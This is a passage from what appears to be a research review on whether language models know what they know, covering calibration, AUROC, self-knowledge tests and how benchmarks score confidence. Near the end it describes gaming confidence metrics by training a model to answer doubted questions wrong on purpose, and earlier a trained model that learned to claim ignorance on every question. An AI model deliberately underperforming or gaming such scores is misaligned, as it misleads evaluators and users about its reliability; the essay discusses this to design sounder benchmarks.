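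A follow-up with 11 models came closer to identifying deference. Abtahi and colleagues reversed the summary of the majority's confidence but left the advisers' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved, which suggests that they relied on the arguments. Mistral Small 3.1 apparently relied on the summary, because its score changed by 11.6 points. The test distinguishes these two ways of using others' views, but it doesn't show whether any of the models knew how reliable its own view was. Abtahi and colleagues say that the benchmark does not measure metacognitive accuracy in the strict sense, because 100 of its 130 cases have no single right answer.

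*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the effects of evidence and pressure more directly. In one scenario, a model judges whether a patient should receive antibiotics. Guo and Cui add a relevant medical fact, a demand from someone with an interest in the decision, both, or neither, and compare the four results. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 36 such scenarios. Differences between the models often changed with the wording of the control condition or the format of the reply, and telling models to resist pressure sometimes pushed them in the opposite direction.

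Even this design measures how a model responds to evidence rather than its self-knowledge. To test self-knowledge, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers and check whether, under the same pressure, the model gives up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

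## Do good results on these tests show self-knowledge?

Good results on these tests do not show self-knowledge on their own. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a model that gives those questions low confidence can be well calibrated and have a good AUROC without any information about what it, in particular, knows. The AUROCs of up to 0.81 that Cacioli measured on MMLU could come partly from estimating how hard questions are for models in general.

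Suppose Models D and E answer the same 100 questions, half of which look easy and half hard. Both models give 90% confidence on the questions that look easy and 40% on those that look hard, although D knows about sport and E knows about opera.

| Questions | Confidence of both models | D's right answers | E's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that look easy | 90% | 45 | 45 (with five different errors) |
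| 20 hard ones about sport | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 20 hard ones about opera | 40% | 0 | 20 |
| 10 other hard ones | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.77. D's ratings are useful, because its 50 low-confidence answers include 30 of its 35 errors. But swapping D's and E's ratings would not change either model's results. On the 50 questions that only one of them gets right, their confidence doesn't indicate which one is right. If D had information about its own knowledge, it would be more confident about sport than about opera.

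### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether real models resemble D and E. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' results. The benchmarks were two mathematics tests, a law test, a scientific programming test, MMLU-Pro, and SQuAD, a reading test that the researchers turned into a general-knowledge test by removing its Wikipedia passages.

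Ordinary correlation can understate how closely two models' yes-or-no replies agree if one model says yes more often than the other. Suppose two models rank the questions by difficulty in the same order, but one says yes to the easiest 20% and the other to the easiest 80%. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.25. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that each model compares a hidden score with its own cut-off, and it estimates how closely the hidden scores agree. For these two models it would be 1. They then used factor analysis to look for the smallest number of shared scales that would explain the correlations among all the models.

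On SQuAD, a single scale explained about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models largely had low confidence on the same questions and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and the law test, where three or four scales seemed to matter. On mathematics and programming, the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

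An earlier account of the project, Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, describes a check on the SQuAD result. By strengthening or weakening one pattern of activity inside Mistral 7B, a model outside the group, the researchers could reproduce any of 19 models' replies with about 80% agreement. Some of that agreement may come from matching how often each model said yes, since two models that each say yes to 90% of questions at random will agree on 82%.

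A shared scale would still be a good guide if it matched the questions' real difficulty. Moran and Whiting placed each question on the main scale of confidence and on the main scale of performance, then correlated the two positions. They repeated this after removing questions on which at least nine in ten models gave the same reply or had the same result.

| Benchmark | Correlation on all questions | After removing near-unanimous ones |
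|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench (mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The models could recognise trivial and hopeless questions, but their shared sense of difficulty was a poor guide to the rest. The drop in correlation probably overstates the problem, because removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation. One exception was when the researchers asked models that had just solved a MathBench problem whether they could have done so with less information. In that case, the correlation barely fell, from 0.36 to 0.34.

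### Is the more confident model the better one?

The factor analysis concerns what models share, so Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to look for knowledge specific to each one. They tested whether a model that says it can answer a question does better on it than a model that says it can't. They scored each pair from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the difference in confidence doesn't predict the difference in results. The average score was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MathBench.

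These scores are slightly better than chance but far below what independent self-knowledge would produce. Moran and Whiting estimated that level by shuffling the questions separately for each model, which keeps the link between each model's confidence and its results but removes anything the models share. The shuffled data gave clearly higher scores than the real data, except on MathBench. So most of the information in one model's confidence also applied to the other model's results.

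Outside MathBench, the small remaining effect disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A strong model that usually says yes and a weak one that usually says no will score above zero even if their responses don't depend on the individual question.

On MathBench the effect held in this comparison, but the apparent evidence of self-knowledge came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before replying. The effect was not significant among pairs in which both models or neither had this training.

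Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as a judgement made without attempting the task, so they exclude estimates that a model makes by attempting it first. A user might not care how a model arrives at a good estimate. But an estimate of this kind takes about as much computation as an answer, and it should be classed as judging an answer afterwards rather than predicting success beforehand.

The study's main weakness is that yes-or-no replies are coarse. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure both answer yes, so the pairwise test cannot detect any self-knowledge reflected in that difference in confidence. Moran and Whiting also asked each question only once. Their results are good evidence that yes-or-no replies contain little information specific to a model, but weaker evidence that the models have no self-knowledge.

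### Can an outsider predict a model's errors as well?

If a model's confidence reflects only how hard a question is for models in general, another model should be able to predict its errors just as well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether a model would get it right. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This is limited evidence because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always expected it to succeed would do equally well.

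When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. In an earlier paper, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) similarly found that on nine of twelve sets of questions, the probabilities of another, often weaker, model predicted GPT-4's errors better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did.

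However, an outside model's success at predicting another model's errors does not rule out private information, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. One model's private signal that it will fail is therefore also a good predictor of the other's failure.

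Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own internal activity as it read the question, and others used another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activity predicted success better in all nine comparisons on factual questions. It had no advantage on mathematics.

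The advantage was small. In a version that added a larger fourth model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual sets. The design also favours the model's own activity, because on these questions any sign of the other model's success points to the wrong answer. But this bias would require a signal specific to the other model, so the result still suggests that some private information exists.

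This is compatible with Moran and Whiting's results, because they studied what models said, while Ashuach and colleagues studied what a researcher could extract from a network. A model might carry a weak signal about its own knowledge without using it when someone asks.

### What models learn when they train on their own results

Training might teach a model to use such a signal. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered MMLU-Pro, medical exams and arithmetic. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the right option.

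The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04 before training. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with their accuracy. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers read the later predictions from a component added to the network instead of asking the models for a number.

Yax and colleagues wanted to know what the models had learned, so they also measured consistency:

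consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities / largest possible entropy

Consistency is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. Consistency is often high when accuracy is high, but it can also be high when the model is wrong. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

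The table shows how closely the trained predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed each measure.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions. The medical test covered topics absent from training, and on that test the model's predicted accuracy followed the consistency of its answers. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

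The other models mostly behaved the same way. After training on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro. Predictions for individual questions also moved from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less like those in training.

Yax and colleagues compare the first pattern to an outsider who has learned from a model's record where it does badly. That knowledge does not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Following consistency is more like looking inward, since it depends on how the model itself responds to the question. It could even separate D from E, if D's answers varied on opera but not on sport. But consistency may be partly shared across models, because a question that makes one model's answers vary may do the same to others.

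A model that judges its answers by their consistency will miss the errors it makes consistently. If its training text has led it to name Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may do so in ten attempts out of ten, just as it names Paris for France. The two answers are then equally consistent, so asking the model again, or training it to report its consistency, does not reveal which one is false. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study had the same trouble with deceptive questions.

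Such errors are common in some models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of the confident errors by models trained to follow instructions persisted over ten further attempts. Among answers with an average probability of at least 95%, agreement between attempts distinguished wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the network's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so it can help detect some confident errors that repeating the question misses.

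### Controls for other shortcuts

Park and colleagues, whose trivia test produced the misleading result for Gemini 3 Flash, list shortcuts besides difficulty, drawn from research on people. Someone may claim to know things out of habit, because the words in a question are familiar, or because the question is easy to read. Park and colleagues cite a memory experiment in which people felt surer of remembering words in large print, although print size did not predict what they remembered.

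Park and colleagues also trained models to recognise what they know. Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and shifts the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earns two marks for a right answer it claimed to know, none for a wrong one, and one for any answer it claimed not to know. When the researchers rewarded only the match between claims and results, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance true.

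With the full scheme, the AUROC of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 0.60 to 0.75 on trivia questions. When the researchers instead trained the same model with a method designed for calibration, its expected calibration error fell from 0.73 to 0.02, but its AUROC reached only 0.64.

The gains also appeared on other sets of questions, in other languages, and when the model could say "I don't know" instead of answering a separate question about its knowledge. These controls make it unlikely that the model had just learned a particular wording. The objection about difficulty still stands, because a hard question usually remains hard in another language or format.

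A control with invented facts comes closer to showing self-knowledge. Park and colleagues taught a small model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to recognise what it knows. Its earlier training could not have made the fictional events familiar. On the fictional questions, its type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which the researchers take as evidence that the model draws on its internal state.

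The other published figures cast doubt on this. After the training, the model's claims matched its results on 48.97% of the fictional questions, down from 53.92%. It got 51.09% of them right, so it would have matched on 48.91% by always claiming not to know. Together with a positive type 2 d′, these figures imply that the model almost never claimed to know an answer. The rise to 0.65 would then depend on a few replies.

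### Do people have anything better?

People also judge their knowledge indirectly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite research by Koriat showing that people's predictions of what they will remember can come from cues such as familiarity rather than from the memory itself. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their visual judgements followed the consistency of those judgements more closely than their accuracy. It would be unfair to expect models to detect errors that people in the same position would also miss.

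This is a good reply to anyone who expects self-knowledge to be direct or infallible, but D's ratings still differ from real self-knowledge. A name can seem familiar to one person and not to another, so the feeling of familiarity carries information about a person's own memory, whereas the length of a question is the same for every reader.

Another reply is that a cue can be useful whatever its source. Knowing which questions are hard helps a lot in deciding which of D's answers to check. Xiao and colleagues showed this with an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on the records of eight models and had no privileged access to most of those models. At an error rate of 5%, its predictions let a user accept 30% more answers than the probabilities of Llama 3 70B did.

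A sense of difficulty is less useful for choosing between models. A company that sends each question to whichever of D and E is more confident would gain nothing from their ratings. Relying on a sense of difficulty is also risky when a model has unusual gaps, because the model will give high confidence to questions that are easy for most models even if it can't answer them. Pareto AI warns that such a signal can pass a test on familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones, where people need it most.

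Ackerman found a weak link between models' choices in his games and their own results, which is some evidence for an internal signal. But his controls for surface features covered how hard the questions were for people, not how other models did on them, so difficulty shared only among models could explain part of the link. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help to predict it better than other models' explanations do. However, a model could know how it behaves and still be unable to tell which facts it knows.

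### Separating useful confidence from self-knowledge

Confidence only has to predict errors to be useful, but privileged self-knowledge has to include something that an outsider could not work out as easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually recognise without watching their own behaviour. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a more exact requirement. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever is not introspecting by this standard, because a nurse could read it too.

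A test of self-knowledge should therefore compare the model's predictions about itself with predictions from other systems. One of these systems should see only the question, since much of a model's apparent self-knowledge may come from information in the question. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that a simple classifier given only the input did as well. Another system should be a model of similar ability. The evaluator can then check whether each model's confidence predicts its own results better than the other model's confidence does, especially on questions that only one of them gets right.

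The evaluator also has to control how much work the model does before it reports its confidence. If the model is allowed to solve the problem first, the outsiders should be too. The test should include questions that the model always gets wrong, because they show whether its confidence reflects more than how firmly it settles on an answer.

A model could pass these tests without having a separate mechanism for monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues point out that every task a language model does, including judging whether a review is positive, depends on its internal activity. Researchers would need evidence about how the network works to show that a model represents its own states as such. The functional sense of metacognition used here does not require such representation.

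Invented facts could provide a cleaner test of self-knowledge than existing benchmarks. An evaluator could make two copies of one model, teach each a different random half of the facts, and ask both how likely they are to correctly answer reworded questions about every fact. Both copies would start with the same sense of how hard each question is, so if each was more confident about the facts it had learned, the difference would have to come from information about its own knowledge.

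## Should confidence be scored in the main benchmarks or in separate tests?

Benchmark designers can treat accuracy as a good enough guide to self-knowledge and measure nothing else, change how the main benchmarks are scored, or build separate tests. The evidence is against the first option. The other two conflict less than they seem to, because changing the scoring affects what developers aim for, while separate tests help find what is wrong with a model.

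### Is accuracy a good enough proxy?

Few researchers argue outright that confidence should go unscored, but anyone who ranks models by accuracy alone acts on that view. It has a respectable precedent in HELM Lite, where Liang and colleagues left out robustness and fairness because both tracked accuracy. If two measures rank models in nearly the same order, the second takes extra work and adds little information. The same reason would have justified dropping calibration if more accurate models were reliably better calibrated.

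Some findings suggest that metacognition improves with capability. Larger models were better calibrated on BIG-bench in 2022, and more capable models generally did better in Ackerman's games. But in HELM, more accurate models were better calibrated on one set of questions and worse on another. Barkan and colleagues found no consistent improvement with capability, and in Cacioli's battery the correlation between accuracy and selective withdrawal was only 0.16. In *ConfidenceBench*, a human tester answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, 12 points below the most accurate model, but had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the best model's 0.103.

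The best evidence for the proxy comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very hard academic questions on which models also state their confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test lists accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the two is −0.83, so more accurate models tend to have lower calibration error.

Most of that could result from higher accuracy alone. Nearly all models are overconfident on these questions, so their calibration error is roughly their stated confidence minus their accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 85 points if it gets 5% of the questions right and 45 points if it gets 45% right. The error falls by almost half, although the stated confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

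The correlation is also weakest among the more accurate models, where people most need it. For the 11 models with accuracy above 30%, it is −0.40, which could easily be due to chance. The models in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. HELM Lite's reason for dropping robustness and fairness therefore doesn't apply to self-knowledge.

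Accuracy is the right measure when nobody will act on a model's confidence. A user who doesn't check any answers is better off with a model that gets 95% right and flags none of its errors than with one that gets 80% right and flags most of them.

### The case for changing the main benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues argue that new hallucination tests will not be enough while most established tests give no credit for "I don't know". They contrast hallucination with a harmless habit, the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of a reply. One test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers its scores on nearly all of them. They also quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which says that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

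The size of the problem depends on how many tests deduct marks for wrong answers and how many marks they deduct. Model A from the running example can either answer all 100 questions or abstain on the 40 it doubts. Abstaining lowers its score by 16 points on a test that deducts nothing for wrong answers. On a test that deducts three marks for each wrong answer, abstaining raises its score by 56 points, from −20 to 36.

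| Tests that deduct three marks | Total lost by abstaining on the others | Total gained on these | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 144 | 56 | Guess |
| 2 of 10 | 128 | 112 | Guess |
| 3 of 10 | 112 | 168 | Abstain |

If the deduction were only one mark, it would take seven tests out of ten. Added tests could therefore change the incentive only if developers and leaderboards gave them a lot of weight, which would make them main benchmarks.

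This calculation assumes that a model follows one policy everywhere. If the instructions state the marking rule, a model could learn to abstain only when wrong answers are penalized. It could then do well on the separate test without lowering its scores on the main benchmarks, but that result would not show how it behaves when an ordinary user asks a question without mentioning any rule. Kalai and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness because it includes a threshold in each prompt.

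The argument also assumes that developers aim for benchmark scores, a practice that *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an opinion article from the University of Sydney, compares to cramming. It is unknown how much of models' guessing this explains. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience while most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined still rewarded guessing, so developers can reduce guessing before those tests change. But AA-Omniscience counts towards a widely used index, so a changed incentive may have contributed to the low rate.

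### The case for separate tests

Even a well-designed marking rule produces a single score, and models can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose three models take a 100-question test that gives one mark for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining.

| | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when it must answer everything | 30 | 65 | 65 |
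| Confidence in its right answers | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Confidence in its wrong answers | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| Questions it answers when it may abstain | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Net score | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Model F lacks knowledge. Its confidence correctly separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, so its developer should teach it more or give it a search tool. Model G lacks monitoring, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Telling it to be more careful would only make it abstain at random or on every question. It needs training in judging its answers, or an outside checker. Model H lacks control. Its confidence distinguishes every error from its correct answers, but it gives the wrong answers anyway. A simple program that withholds answers with confidence below 50% would raise its net score from 30 to 65.

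Accuracy would distinguish F from G and H, but distinguishing G from H also requires confidence ratings, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments. Cacioli therefore recommends reporting metacognitive measures alongside accuracy, not in place of it. He also warns that if developers train a model to stand by more of its answers without making it less accurate, current benchmarks will not reveal any harm.

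This is an argument for separate measurements, though these can sometimes use existing questions. An evaluator could record models' confidence and choices on MMLU's own questions. New questions are needed to test things an exam cannot, such as whether a model notices that a request lacks essential information. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench scores coding agents on recognising such gaps and asking useful questions about them. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. New questions can also include deceptive ones that both people and models confidently get wrong.

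In 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, held a hackathon to produce more tests like these. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* named metacognition as one of the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation, along with learning, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google plans to keep the test questions private, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and place each AI system within the range of human results.

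Cacioli built the help-seeking part of his battery for the hackathon and ran the whole battery on Kaggle's platform. It has no human results yet, so it can be used to compare models but not for the last step of Google's plan. Another entrant, zxsimon, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* entering one benchmark for metacognition and another for executive functions. The executive functions benchmark won its track. A competition like this is a good way to generate ideas, but it gives developers no reason to report results on any particular test.

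### Humanity's Last Exam as a compromise

Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark, measures confidence without letting it affect the marks for answers. For each of 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts, the evaluator prompts the model for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The calibration error is similar to the expected calibration error described earlier, except that the evaluator squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count for more. Model C in the running example would have an error of 32 points by this method instead of 25.

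When the test came out in January 2025, models got less than 10% of the questions right, with calibration errors above 80. Scale Labs now lists a top accuracy of 54.8%, from a model with a calibration error of 39. The second-placed model has the lowest calibration error, at 20.

A lower error can come from lower confidence alone. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing each model's confidence ratings with random numbers from 0 to 100.

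| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

o3 looked far better calibrated than its predecessors, but it did no better than random numbers, allowing for chance. Its ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale and showed no clear relationship with accuracy. The other three did worse than random because they were so confident. AUROC would have exposed the problem directly, and Scale already has what it needs to calculate it, since it records a confidence rating and a mark for every answer.

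The way the questions were chosen also makes models look overconfident. Experts could submit a question for review only if several leading models had failed it. If a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but a test made up of the 100 questions it got wrong would show it to be overconfident by 90 points. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which don't fail on exactly the same questions. But it is a reason to doubt Scale Labs' view that the high errors at launch were strong evidence of hallucination. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, reports that mistakes in the questions also bias both accuracy and calibration.

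Reporting calibration error has little effect on developers' incentives. Scale Labs calls it an important metric but ranks models by accuracy. Its entry for a recent model, Sonnet 5.5, gives an accuracy of 46.12% but doesn't report calibration error. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists only accuracy. It collects scores that developers have announced, such as 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Developers may publish confidence results in their technical reports, but these don't affect a model's place in either ranking.

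### What it would cost to score confidence

HELM stopped scoring calibration because token probabilities were hidden, but evaluators can now largely avoid that problem by asking models to state their confidence. Asking each question repeatedly is sometimes more accurate, but Han and colleagues say it takes about 100 times the computation, which they consider prohibitive for hard reasoning tests.

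A harder problem is that stated confidence depends on the prompt. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, o3 got about 97% right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with a calibration error of 24. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9 and its accuracy stayed the same, although it didn't supply the explanation. The other models' errors did not change, so the added request altered how o3 compared with them. The available options can matter too. On the unanswerable questions in *ConfidenceBench*, models tended to state 25%, the figure that stood for "I don't know", even though they guessed right far more often than that. A benchmark that ranked models by confidence would need to fix its wording in advance and check the ranking against several alternative wordings.

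Rewarding confidence would also give developers a new score to game. Calibration error is the easiest target, because a model can lower it by reporting its usual accuracy as its confidence on every question. AUROC and the Brier score resist that trick, but a developer could still improve Model A's results on both by training it to give a deliberately wrong answer, with 0% confidence, to each of the 40 questions it doubts.

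| | Model A | Model A with deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 54% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.054 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Both confidence measures improve although the model has become less useful. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy removes the temptation. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p honestly, it earns on average

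p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so a model always scores best by giving its most likely answer. But the total again mixes knowledge with self-knowledge, so evaluators would still need to report its components separately.

Finally, some benchmarks no longer produce enough errors to measure sensitivity. According to Scale Labs, Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, or all but six per 1,000. Harder tests produce enough errors for longer, but not indefinitely. Claude Fable 5.2 already gets 80% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The remaining 200 or so errors are enough to measure sensitivity overall, but not in every subject.

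### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Researchers can find out whether accuracy can stand in for self-knowledge, and whether models can follow a stated threshold, by testing more models on more questions. The results so far are clearer on the first point than on the second, because Moon's most detailed experiments used small models.

The dispute over whether extra tests are enough is mainly about incentives, and no experiment on a model can show which score a company will advertise or train for. A better test would be to watch how new models behave after a major leaderboard starts deducting marks for wrong answers. If Kalai and colleagues are right, new models should abstain more, including on questions that don't mention a penalty, and the increase should be larger in models from companies that compete for a place on that leaderboard.

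The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to match penalties to that harm, and would accept somewhat arbitrary confidence thresholds. A hospital could then compare models at a 90% threshold and a quiz app developer at 50%, and they might reasonably choose different models.
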